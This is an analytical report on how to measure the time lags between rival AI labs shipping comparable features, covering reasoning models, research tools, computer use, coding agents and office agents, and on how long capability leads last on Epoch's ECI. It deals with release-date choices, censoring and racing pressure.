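# Time lags between rival AI labs shipping comparable features, and what they show about racing pressure

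## What is a release lag, and how is it measured?

When one AI company releases a new kind of product, its rivals often release something similar soon afterwards. The release lag is the time between the leader's release and the follower's. People often take short lags as evidence that the companies are racing each other.

The companies compared here are frontier labs, whose best models are at or near the highest capability available. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks, lists eight for the years 2023 to 2026: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral AI in France. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI ever held the top position in those years. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, has since joined the leading group.

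These labs' models perform similarly and tend to launch in clusters, which is why their release dates look like competitive moves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 four of the labs were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists model launches by xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot between July 8 and July 16.

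*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the same interval for 46 major product innovations, timing how long each was on sale before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. Lags were shrinking for a century before today's AI labs existed, so a short lag between those labs can't be explained by racing alone.

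### Which day counts as the release

Calculating a release lag only requires subtracting one release date from another, but a product has several possible release dates. A lab may announce it, give a limited preview to a few testers, open it to paying customers, and only later make it generally available. Each of these is a release stage, and the choice of stage can affect the measured lag more than anything the rival does.

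A measured lag can change by months depending on whether it is based on announcement or release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, lists both dates for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. That gap of 117 days is longer than many of the lags people want to measure.

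The lag between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, depends on which OpenAI date is used. It is 66 days from o3's announcement but minus 51 days from o3's release, which came after Anthropic's. OpenAI also released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January, and using that date gives a lag of 24 days.

The choice also affects how long a model appears to have led the field. By Epoch's dates, o3's predecessor o1 was the most capable model for 98 days from 17 December 2024. If Epoch had dated o3 by its announcement, o1's lead would have lasted three days.

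o3 is an extreme case, but smaller discrepancies are common. Epoch's two dates for xAI's Grok-3 mini are 49 days apart. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it published the model's weights, the numbers that let others run it on their own machines. And availability can lapse after launch: *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

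*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recommends recording the dates of announcement, hosted access, weight release and deployment separately. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a single date for each model, the earlier of Artificial Analysis's release date and the first week of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models. Either approach works for measuring lags if it is applied to both products in the same way. Comparing the leader's announcement with the follower's general availability overstates the lag, and the reverse understates it. For most purposes, the best single choice is probably the first day an ordinary customer could use the product, with the announcement date given beside it.

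### What counts as comparable

Measuring a lag also requires a matched feature, meaning products from different labs that do the same job for the user. The standard can be a function match, where the rival's product does the same kind of task, whatever its quality, or a performance match, where it must reach the leader's score on a stated test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches o3 in function but not in performance, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single score for general capability. It scores 141.8 to o3's 147.1. xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, also scores 147.1, which gives a lag of 84 days after o3's release. But Google had released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5 June that scores 146.2, well within the margin of error. If that counts as a match, the lag is 50 days.

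Function matches are easy to find, but a lab can put out a thin version of a rival's product and claim to have caught up. Performance matches are more demanding, but they depend heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, takes each open-weight model that beat all earlier open ones and finds the earliest proprietary model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The gaps run from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The shortest is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, which equalled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February. But on the ECI, V4 Pro scores 149.7, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out. Epoch's uncertainty range for V4 Pro (146.9 to 156.9) includes both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, so a few points of noise in a score can change the measured lag by half a year.

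The measured lag also depends on which release the count starts from. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* counts from the first closed model of each technical era, instead of from the nearest equal, and finds that open models take half as long to catch up with each generation. Indexes can also change over time. In November 2026, the website Globaia stopped using the Intelligence Index for its chart of the AI race because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models, so the older ones were no longer comparable.

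### Which followers to count

Most lists give the lag to the first follower, the first rival to release a comparable feature. This is a reasonable number to want, since it tells the leader how long it had the market to itself. But it depends on how many rivals there are. Commey's paper has a formula that shows why, although he uses it for a different problem, how soon someone without access to a restricted model finds a substitute through one of several channels. Suppose rival *j* arrives at a random time *T<sub>j</sub>*, with a constant chance λ<sub>j</sub> of arriving on any given day, independently of the others. Then the first arrival also has a constant daily chance, and it is the sum:

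min(*T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T<sub>n</sub>*) ~ Exp(λ<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>)

If every rival takes 200 days on average, a leader with one rival can expect 200 days alone. With four rivals it can expect 50 days, and with eight it can expect 25. The lead shrinks even though no lab in this example works faster or responds to the leader. Real labs are not independent, since they read the same research and wait for the same chips, so their releases bunch together and the effect is weaker than in this example. The effect is still a good reason to report the lags of all followers as well as the first.

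Counting all followers means accounting for labs that have not followed yet. Statisticians call these cases censored, because only a minimum lag is known. For example, a leader might have five rivals, of which one follows after 60 days, one follows after 120, and three still have not followed on day 200. The two known lags average 90 days, but the median lag for all five rivals is more than 200 days, because three of them have taken longer than that. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps the labs that have not followed in the calculation. Each time a rival follows, the estimator multiplies the share of rivals still without a match by the fraction of the remaining ones that did not follow that day. In this example, the share falls to 4/5 on day 60 and 3/5 on day 120, then stays there. Epoch has the same problem with the model currently at the top of its index, and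 notes that this model's lead is measured only to the end of the data.

Leaving out censored cases especially distorts trends. A feature that first appeared two months ago cannot contribute a lag longer than two months, so in a list of only completed matches, the newest lags will tend to look shorter than the old ones even if labs are matching each other no faster than before.

Most lists also leave out features that nobody copied, because whoever compiles the list starts from pairs of similar products. Say the labs launch ten features in a year, and rivals copy six of them within about 60 days and ignore the other four. The list will show six features and a typical lag of 60 days. The missing four are the cases needed to judge how much pressure the labs were under, since a lab that can ignore a rival's launch is presumably not very afraid of it. (Agarwal and Gort's sample may have a similar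 tilt, because a product that never attracted a competitor is less likely to be recorded as a major innovation.) A fairer method would start with everything a lab launched in some period and then look for matches, though this takes much more work.

### Lag and cadence

Release cadence is the time between successive releases, by one lab or by all labs together. It doesn't pair comparable features, so the next release after a research tool might be a video generator, but people often quote it as if it were a lag.

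One widely quoted cadence figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest. Using Artificial Analysis data, ARK put the median gap between frontier releases by five US labs at 37.5 days in 2023 and 11 days in early 2026. Epoch's dates reproduce the second number for one selection of models:

| Date (2026) | Model | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | start |
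| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 0 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 14 |
| 8 April | Muse Spark (Meta) | 34 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 8 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 |

The six gaps have a median of 11 days, but this figure is sensitive to how launches are counted. Treating the two launches of 5 February as one event raises it to 14 days, as does starting instead from OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.2, released on 11 December. Adding xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released on 17 April, lowers it to 8.

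The last of these changes follows a general rule. If *n* labs each release a major model every *d* days on average, together they release one every *d*/*n* days. With *d* at 120, three labs produce a release every 40 days, five every 24, and seven about every 17. This is true even if the labs don't know about one another. Splitting a model into several sizes also shortens the average interval between releases, if each size counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, arrived in July 2026 as three models.

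Published counts fit this prediction. Berjikly, in *Still So Early*, follows three labs and gets an average gap of 15 days in 2026. ARK follows five labs and gets 11 days. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, follows seven and gets 8 days. The three counts roughly agree once each gap is multiplied by the number of labs, which gives one major release per lab every 45 to 56 days.

Extra labs explain only part of the change since 2023. Berjikly's average gap was 51 days in 2023 for the same number of labs, so each lab was releasing about three and a half times as often by 2026. Segreto's gap was 38 days in 2023, and some of the fall since then comes from new entrants, because several of the seven labs had barely started that year.

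How much each lab has sped up depends on what counts as a release. The blog post *Plotting AI model release cadence* leaves out minor versions and counts 13 major releases from Anthropic and 7 from Meta between early 2023 and mid-2026. It finds that only two of five labs are accelerating. The investor Tunguz counts about two new models every three days from the major labs since November 2025, with no upward trend. When he includes only releases that raised the best score on the Intelligence Index by three points or more, the median gap between them is about three and a half months.

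Researchers measuring progress have to correct for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran its analysis once on models that beat every earlier one and again on the main numbered releases of three labs. It also drew straight lines between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster improvement.

### Racing pressure

Racing pressure is the extent to which fear of losing ground to a rival makes a lab develop or release a feature sooner than it otherwise would. Measuring it in days would mean subtracting the actual release date from the date on which the lab would have released the feature with no rival to worry about. Racing pressure is hard to observe because only the actual release date is on record.

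A release lag can be short even without racing pressure, because a lab working on its own schedule may happen to release a product ten days after a rival does. The lag can also be long under severe pressure. A lab that puts all other work aside and finishes six months sooner may still release its product 200 days after the rival. Pressure on the leader lengthens the lag. If the leader releases its product a month early for fear of coming second, the measured lag grows by a month.

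Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and took the top place on the Intelligence Index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* calls this a competitive response. It also mentions speculation that US labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but says that no public evidence confirms it. The lag alone doesn't show whether Anthropic brought forward a model it had been holding back, which would be racing pressure, or kept to a date set weeks earlier, which would make the timing a coincidence.

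Zhang and colleagues study pressure without using lags, by estimating what it costs a lab to be overtaken. On OpenRouter, a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies take four fifths of what it loses. That would be a strong motive to hurry, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing one line of text. Even among them, a frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming but does not decay in translation. The market was also growing so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale a year later brought in about as much money as before.

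## How long did rivals take to match reasoning models, research tools and agents?

Between September 2024 and January 2026, frontier labs introduced five kinds of product that rivals later matched: reasoning models, research tools, agents that operate a computer, coding agents and office agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each lag below is measured from the leader's first public release to the follower's. A public preview or beta counts as a release, but a prototype limited to testers the company chose does not.

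Most of the dates come from the companies' own announcements. The dates for the office agents come from a news article. For DeepSeek R1, the finished version of o1, and the agents Operator, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the exact days are the ones usually given.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to ChatGPT's Plus and Team subscribers, who could send it 30 messages a week, and to developers in its top usage tier. The model couldn't browse the web or read uploaded files. OpenAI (2024) said its ordinary model, GPT-4o, would be more capable in many common cases, but the new model was better at hard problems in maths, science and code. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the reasoning model solved 83% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 13%. The 83% seems to belong to the next version of o1, which OpenAI was still developing, so rivals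 had both the preview and a stronger unreleased model to match from the first day.

To match either, a rival had to reproduce a training method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. According to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a lab starts with a strong conventional language model and gives it a very large number of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. After each attempt, training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. The hard part is finding a recipe that works, so the lab tries variations on small models before committing to a full-sized run that can take months.

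DeepSeek was the first to follow, with R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, after 69 days. People could use it on DeepSeek's chat site, but the weights and the developer version came later. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a public preview on 19 December (98 days), at first only in AI Studio, its site for developers. DeepSeek released the full R1, with downloadable weights, on 20 January 2025 (130 days).

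xAI's reasoning model was part of Grok 3, which it presented in a livestream late on 17 February, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported. United Nations University uses that day in its list of launches. But xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the post that opened the reasoning mode to subscribers of the social network X, has the date 19 February, which makes the lag 160 days. Anthropic came last of these labs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February (165 days). Every Claude user got the model that day, though only paying customers got its thinking mode.

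All of these models match o1-preview in function, and R1-Lite also matched its performance on some tests. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that R1-Lite had reached o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition maths problems. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts R1-Lite slightly ahead in competitive programming too, with a rating of 1,450 to 1,428, but behind on graduate-level science, practical coding tasks and logic puzzles. R1-Lite's maths result also depended on how long it could think. It solved 21% of the AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. Only the longer runs beat o1-preview, and users of the chat site could not control the length. The 69-day lag is therefore the time taken to match o1-preview's performance on contest problems,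 but only its function for most other work.

By the time the full R1 came out, OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with the finished o1, which was harder for rivals to match. Second Thoughts quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought R1 was "still a notch below o1" in output quality. Scores that OpenAI published two weeks after R1's release put the two about level on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. o1 scored 9.1% and R1 scored 9.4%, although R1 was tested only on the questions without images. Google's thinking model scored 6.2%.

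Google seems to have released its first version early, planning to improve it in public. It released an update 33 days later, on 21 January. 9to5Google (2025) reports that the update scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A lab that releases early and improves quickly has a shorter function lag than one that waits for the better version, even if both have the better version ready on the same day.

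xAI waited longer and arrived with a stronger model. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3's reasoning mode scored 85% on GPQA, against 80% for o3-mini, the model that OpenAI had released only 19 days before xAI's post. By that measure xAI had passed OpenAI's newest reasoning model as well as the one from September. This result needs some caution, because xAI tested Grok 3 with a large amount of computation. For its 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, it used a setting in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. People who pressed the Think button presumably got one answer.

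Claude 3.7 Sonnet is difficult to place on the same scale, because a performance lag based on maths contests would make Anthropic look slow, while one based on software repair would make it the new leader. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) says the company worked somewhat less on competition problems in maths and computer science and more on the tasks that businesses use models for. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the model solved 63.7% of the 489 problems that ran on Anthropic's systems. With several attempts at each problem and a second model to choose among them, it solved 70.3%. Anthropic reported this as the best result so far.

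These lags leave out the labs that had not yet released a reasoning model. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) lists only two big model families without an official one when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Mistral's and Meta's Llama. Alibaba already had one, called QwQ. If all seven other labs on the list of eight count as OpenAI's rivals, five had followed by day 165 and two had not. The median lag for the seven is that of the fourth lab to follow, about 160 days. For the four labs with dates above, counting DeepSeek once, the median is only 129 days. The difference comes mainly from including the two late labs.

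### Research tools

Google led in research tools. It released Gemini Deep Research on 11 December 2024, starting in English, to subscribers of its paid plan, Gemini Advanced. According to *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024), the tool responds to a question by drafting a research plan, which the user can change or approve. It then searches the web and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next. After a few minutes, it writes a report with links to its sources.

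OpenAI released a product with the same name on 2 February 2025, 53 days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it also searches in repeated steps and writes a report with citations, but it runs for 5 to 30 minutes and can analyse data with code and read files the user uploads. Perplexity, an AI search company that is not a frontier lab, launched its own Deep Research on 14 February (65 days). xAI included a tool called DeepSearch with Grok 3 (70 days). Anthropic released its tool on 15 April (125 days), and *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes it as searching a user's Google Workspace as well as the web.

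The research tools from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity are unusually clear matches in function. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, thought that all three did "effectively the same thing", which was to gather information from many websites and have a model turn it into a report.

Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* gave the same query to both tools and found Google's report shallower in every way, at only around 2,000 words. Google's tool ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a conventional model, while OpenAI's ran on a version of o3 trained specifically on difficult browsing tasks. OpenAI took 53 days to match the function of Google's tool, but its reports were better from launch, which left Google behind on quality.

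OpenAI's research tool came out 73 days before o3. It was partly a product of the reasoning work that had produced o1, so a lab that was ahead in reasoning also had a head start on research tools. The lags for the two kinds of product are therefore not independent observations.

The lag in research tools depends a lot on the customer's subscription. OpenAI began with Pro subscribers, but excluded those in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area until 5 February. Plus subscribers got the tool on 25 February, and free users got a small monthly allowance of a lighter version on 24 April. OpenAI's lag behind Google was therefore 53 days for American Pro subscribers, 56 for British ones, 76 for Plus subscribers and 134 for free users.

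Perplexity made its research tool available to everyone on the first day. Engadget's *Perplexity has its own 'Deep Research' tool now too* (2025) gives the limits as 5 queries a day for non-subscribers and 500 for subscribers. Google and OpenAI still required a subscription that day, so Perplexity, the third company to release a research tool, was the first of the three to offer one without a subscription. Anthropic restricted access further, to its Max, Team and Enterprise plans, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Research Beta and Google Workspace Access for Claude*. Its 125-day lag would therefore be longer for a customer on the standard paid plan.

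### Computer use

Computer use means a model operates software as a person would, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic dates its public beta of computer use to 22 October 2024, when it released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The beta was a tool for developers to build on, not a finished product for the public.

Google showed a comparable agent, Project Mariner, 50 days later, on 11 December, but only trusted testers could use it. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* describes it as an early research prototype that used a Chrome extension to read the page and to type, scroll and click in the active tab. It had to ask the user before sensitive actions such as a purchase. Google reported that Mariner completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test of browsing agents, but said it was slow and not always accurate.

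OpenAI previewed Operator, an agent that performs tasks in a web browser, in January 2025. GDN Online's *OpenAI launches new AI tool to facilitate research tasks* calls it the company's first agent of that year. The preview is usually dated 23 January, 93 days after Anthropic's comparable feature. OpenAI later combined Operator's ability to use a browser with its research tool in ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025.

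Developers who wanted to build on Google's models had to wait much longer. According to its developer changelog, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as a preview on 7 October 2025, 350 days after Anthropic's beta. When Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, it still called the feature a public preview.

Google followed Anthropic's computer use release with a prototype after 50 days and a developer tool after 350 days. It opened Mariner to paying subscribers between those dates. The developer tool is the closer match to what Anthropic released. But the prototype shows that Google was working on computer use by the end of 2024, so lack of interest can't explain the 350 days. The agent may not have been reliable enough to sell, or other products may have come first.

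### Coding agents

Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A developer describes a job, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and can send the result to GitHub, where many programmers store their work.

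OpenAI's Codex CLI, which also runs in a terminal, followed on 16 April, 51 days after Claude Code. OpenAI then added a cloud-based coding agent, Codex, to ChatGPT. *Competitive AI Timeline 2025-2026*, a chronology on a personal website, dates it to 16 May (81 days). Google's Gemini CLI came out on 25 June (121 days). Whether OpenAI's cloud or terminal agent is the better match for Claude Code depends on how the developer prefers to work.

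In the same chronology, Claude Code left preview on 22 May. If that date counts as its release, OpenAI was six days ahead of Anthropic with the launch of Codex in ChatGPT, even though Claude Code had already been in use for almost three months.

Whether Anthropic was first is also debatable. On 11 December 2024, Google had announced Jules, an agent that plans and carries out fixes for faults reported on GitHub. Jules was an experiment, like Mariner, but if announcements counted, Google would be the leader and Anthropic would have followed 75 days later. Startups had built coding agents even earlier. One of them, Cognition, which makes Devin, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. Claude Code's date marks when the frontier labs began to sell such agents themselves, and the labs that followed had examples besides Claude Code to learn from.

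### Office agents

Office agents extend the same idea to people who don't program. Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, using the software around Claude Code that lets a model plan, call tools and check its results. *The Great AI Agent Convergence*, a news article, lists five companies that followed within four months:

- Perplexity released Perplexity Computer on 25 February (44 days). It divides a task among nineteen models.
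- Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March (56 days), and the first customers got a preview late that month (about 75 days).
- OpenAI rebuilt its Codex desktop app on 16 April (94 days), adding computer use, ninety plugins, a lasting memory and scheduled tasks.
- Google launched an agent platform and a companion for its office programs on 22 April (100 days), with an inbox for agents that work over long periods.
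- Amazon released a desktop app called Quick on 28 April (106 days), which monitors things in the background and connects to Google's and Microsoft's office programs.

The article calls these products nearly identical and says that six leading labs developed them independently, but its own details contradict the claim of independence. Perplexity Computer uses Anthropic's Claude Opus as its main reasoning model, and Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's technology. The two quickest followers were therefore customers of Anthropic, the leader, and could build their products without training a model. Their lags are weak evidence of how quickly a rival lab can reproduce Anthropic's work. OpenAI, the first frontier lab to follow, took 94 days, more than twice Perplexity's 44.

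"Nearly identical" also overstates how similar the products were. OpenAI's was a programming app with new abilities, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as "a general agent harness that happens to write software." Google's was partly a platform on which companies could build their own agents. One or both might not count as a match under a strict test, which would require that an office worker with no technical knowledge could hand over a job and get back finished work.

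OpenAI was the leader if the count starts with ChatGPT agent, which could already browse the web and carry out tasks for ordinary users in July 2025, 179 days before Anthropic released Cowork. The count can also start with Cowork, because it applied the methods of coding agents to office work and most of the later products did the same. The choice is a judgement, and it determines whether Anthropic was half a year behind or three months ahead.

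### Slow and missing matches

In each of the five families above, a rival followed fairly quickly, but a list like this leaves out features that nobody copied. The announcement pages for these products describe at least one feature that the leading lab chose not to match.

R1-Lite made its reasoning visible, showing users its full chain of thought as it worked. Google's Flash Thinking did the same 29 days later, Grok 3 after 91 days and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 96. OpenAI did not, and in late January 2025 o1's users still saw only a brief and possibly unreliable summary, according to Second Thoughts. There was some demand for visible reasoning, since many people liked R1 partly because they could read its reasoning.

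OpenAI could have matched this feature at any time, because o1 was already writing the reasoning text and OpenAI was hiding it. Rivals matched the other four families of agents and tools even though those required months of engineering. Here the engineering was trivial, but OpenAI, which had started the category, held out against several rivals. A release lag therefore reflects both how hard a feature is to build and whether a lab chooses to follow, and a lab can choose not to even when all its competitors have shipped the feature.

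The slower labs are easy to overlook too. Meta isn't among the dated followers in any of the five families. *Competitive AI Timeline 2025-2026* suggests that Mistral had a research tool and a coding product at some point before March 2026, but most accounts of the race don't mention them. Including these labs' lags, or counting their products as still missing, would probably raise the medians for all followers in the table below, but not those for first followers.

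### The lags together

The table gives each lag in days. Asterisks mark companies that are not frontier labs. Each company appears once in each family, with its earliest public match, except that Google's computer-use lag is for its developer tool. The last column recalculates the lag from general availability for the two families where this is practical.

| Feature | Leader and date | First follower | Later followers | From general availability |
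|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, 12 Sept 2024 | DeepSeek 69 | Google 98, xAI 160, Anthropic 165 | DeepSeek 46, Anthropic 81, Google 194 |
| Computer use | Anthropic, 22 Oct 2024 | OpenAI 93 | Google 350 | – |
| Research tools | Google, 11 Dec 2024 | OpenAI 53 | Perplexity* 65, xAI 70, Anthropic 125 | Perplexity* 65, OpenAI 76 |
| Coding agents | Anthropic, 24 Feb 2025 | OpenAI 51 | Google 121 | – |
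| Office agents | Anthropic, 12 Jan 2026 | Perplexity* 44 | Microsoft* about 75, OpenAI 94, Google 100, Amazon* 106 | – |
| **Median, all companies** | | 53 | 94 (all followers) | 76 |
| **Median, frontier labs only** | | 69 | 98 (all followers) | 78.5 |

After a frontier lab introduced one of these features, the first rival lab typically matched it in a little over two months, and the median lag among all frontier labs that followed was a little over three. That median is fairly robust. It falls from 98 days to 94 if Google's prototype replaces its developer tool in the computer-use row, and adding Alibaba's QwQ, which is missing from the table, would change it by no more than two days.

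The figure for first followers mostly describes OpenAI, which was the first frontier lab to follow in all four families that it didn't start, with lags between 51 and 94 days. The other labs were usually slower. Google, for instance, led in one of the five families and lagged in the other four, by at least 98 days. A catch-up time of two or three months therefore describes OpenAI more accurately than it describes rivals in general.

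When lags are calculated from general availability, the start date for reasoning models is 5 December 2024, when OpenAI took o1 out of preview on the first day of its "12 Days" series of announcements (BGR, *This Is Google's Answer To ChatGPT o1 Reasoning AI*, 2024). A research tool counts as generally available once all of a company's ordinary paying subscribers can use it, which rules out the betas from xAI and Anthropic. The calculation excludes computer use because Google's version was still a preview in mid-2026, and coding agents because OpenAI and Google each have several overlapping ones at different stages.

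The median lag for the remaining five matches barely changes, from 69 days at first public release to 76 at general availability, but individual lags change considerably. Anthropic's lag in reasoning models falls from 165 days to 81, because Anthropic skipped the preview and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet straight on general release. Google's rises from 98 days to 194, because its first stable reasoning models, two versions of Gemini 2.5, came out on 17 June 2025. Google never took its earlier model, Flash Thinking, out of the experimental stage and scheduled it for shutdown in December 2025. Google therefore goes from more than two months ahead of Anthropic at first release to almost four months behind at general availability.

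Some of this reflects how companies use labels. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025, then shut it down in March 2026 and redirected its users to the next version, which was also a preview. Developers had used Gemini 3 Pro for almost four months without Google ever declaring it generally available. The lags from first public release are therefore probably the better guide to when people could use a rival's product, and the lags from general availability are more useful as a check.

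Lags appear to have shortened between 2024 and 2026, but the table isn't enough to be sure. In order of the leader's release, the first-follower lags for all companies are 69, 93, 53, 51 and 44 days. In nine of the ten possible pairs of features, the later feature has the shorter lag. If the order were random, a pattern at least this strong would appear in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time.

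If only frontier labs count, the last number rises from 44 to 94 and the decline disappears. The later feature then has the shorter lag in five of the ten pairs and the longer lag in the rest. The whole trend depends on whether Perplexity, which built its agent mainly on Anthropic's own model, counts as having matched Anthropic. The fifth feature, office agents, came almost eleven months after the fourth and is the only evidence on 2026. Five features are too few to show whether rivals are catching up faster.

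## How long does a lead in overall capability last?

A lab can match a rival's research tool in two months while its underlying model stays well behind. Measuring a lead in overall capability requires a common scale, such as Epoch's ECI, for models evaluated on different benchmarks.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with today's models, because older models score almost nothing on tests that are hard enough for new ones, and the tests that suited GPT-4 are now too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, adapts a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together so that students who sat different exams can be compared. In the ECI, models replace the students and whole benchmarks replace the questions.

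Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI) and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well when their capability is close to its difficulty, but gives little information about models far above or below it.

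Epoch estimates all these numbers together, using only the benchmark scores, so new results for one model can change the estimates for others. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. At that rate, an 8-point gap is about a threefold difference in task length.

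### Points and months

A gap in points compares two models on the same day. A gap in months is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the frontier rises steadily, converting one to the other is simple:

months behind = 12 × points behind / points gained per year

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. A 3-point gap equals 2.6 months of progress at the faster rate and 6 months at the slower one. Faster progress therefore shortens a lead measured in months even if the gap in points stays the same.

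### How long one model stays on top

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, the longest lead on record. The next longest were o1's 98 days and o1-mini's 96. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

GPT-4's lead may not have ended after 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, but the two models score 126.5 and 126.2 in Epoch AI's newer table, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. If a new leader had to win by at least a point, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, until an updated GPT-4 Turbo came out in April.

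GPT-4's lead lasted partly because it started well ahead. Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months later, scored almost 7 points lower. The lead also lasted because the best models barely improved. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI built GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

### When did one model overtake another?

Two pairs of models from Epoch AI's table show how hard it is to date the end of a lead:

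| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |

At face value, OpenAI overtook Google after 23 days, and Anthropic overtook GPT-5.5 after 47. But the ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are nearly identical. If neither GPT-5.2 nor the Pro version released the same day was really better than Gemini 3 Pro, Google's lead lasted 79 days, until GPT-5.3 Codex arrived on 5 February.

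The ranges for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 overlap too, though less, but overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal. The newer table has narrower ranges, based on a revised method. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, those ranges imply a chance of about 56% that GPT-5.2 is better than Gemini 3 Pro, and about 94% that Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough because errors in the index are probably correlated.

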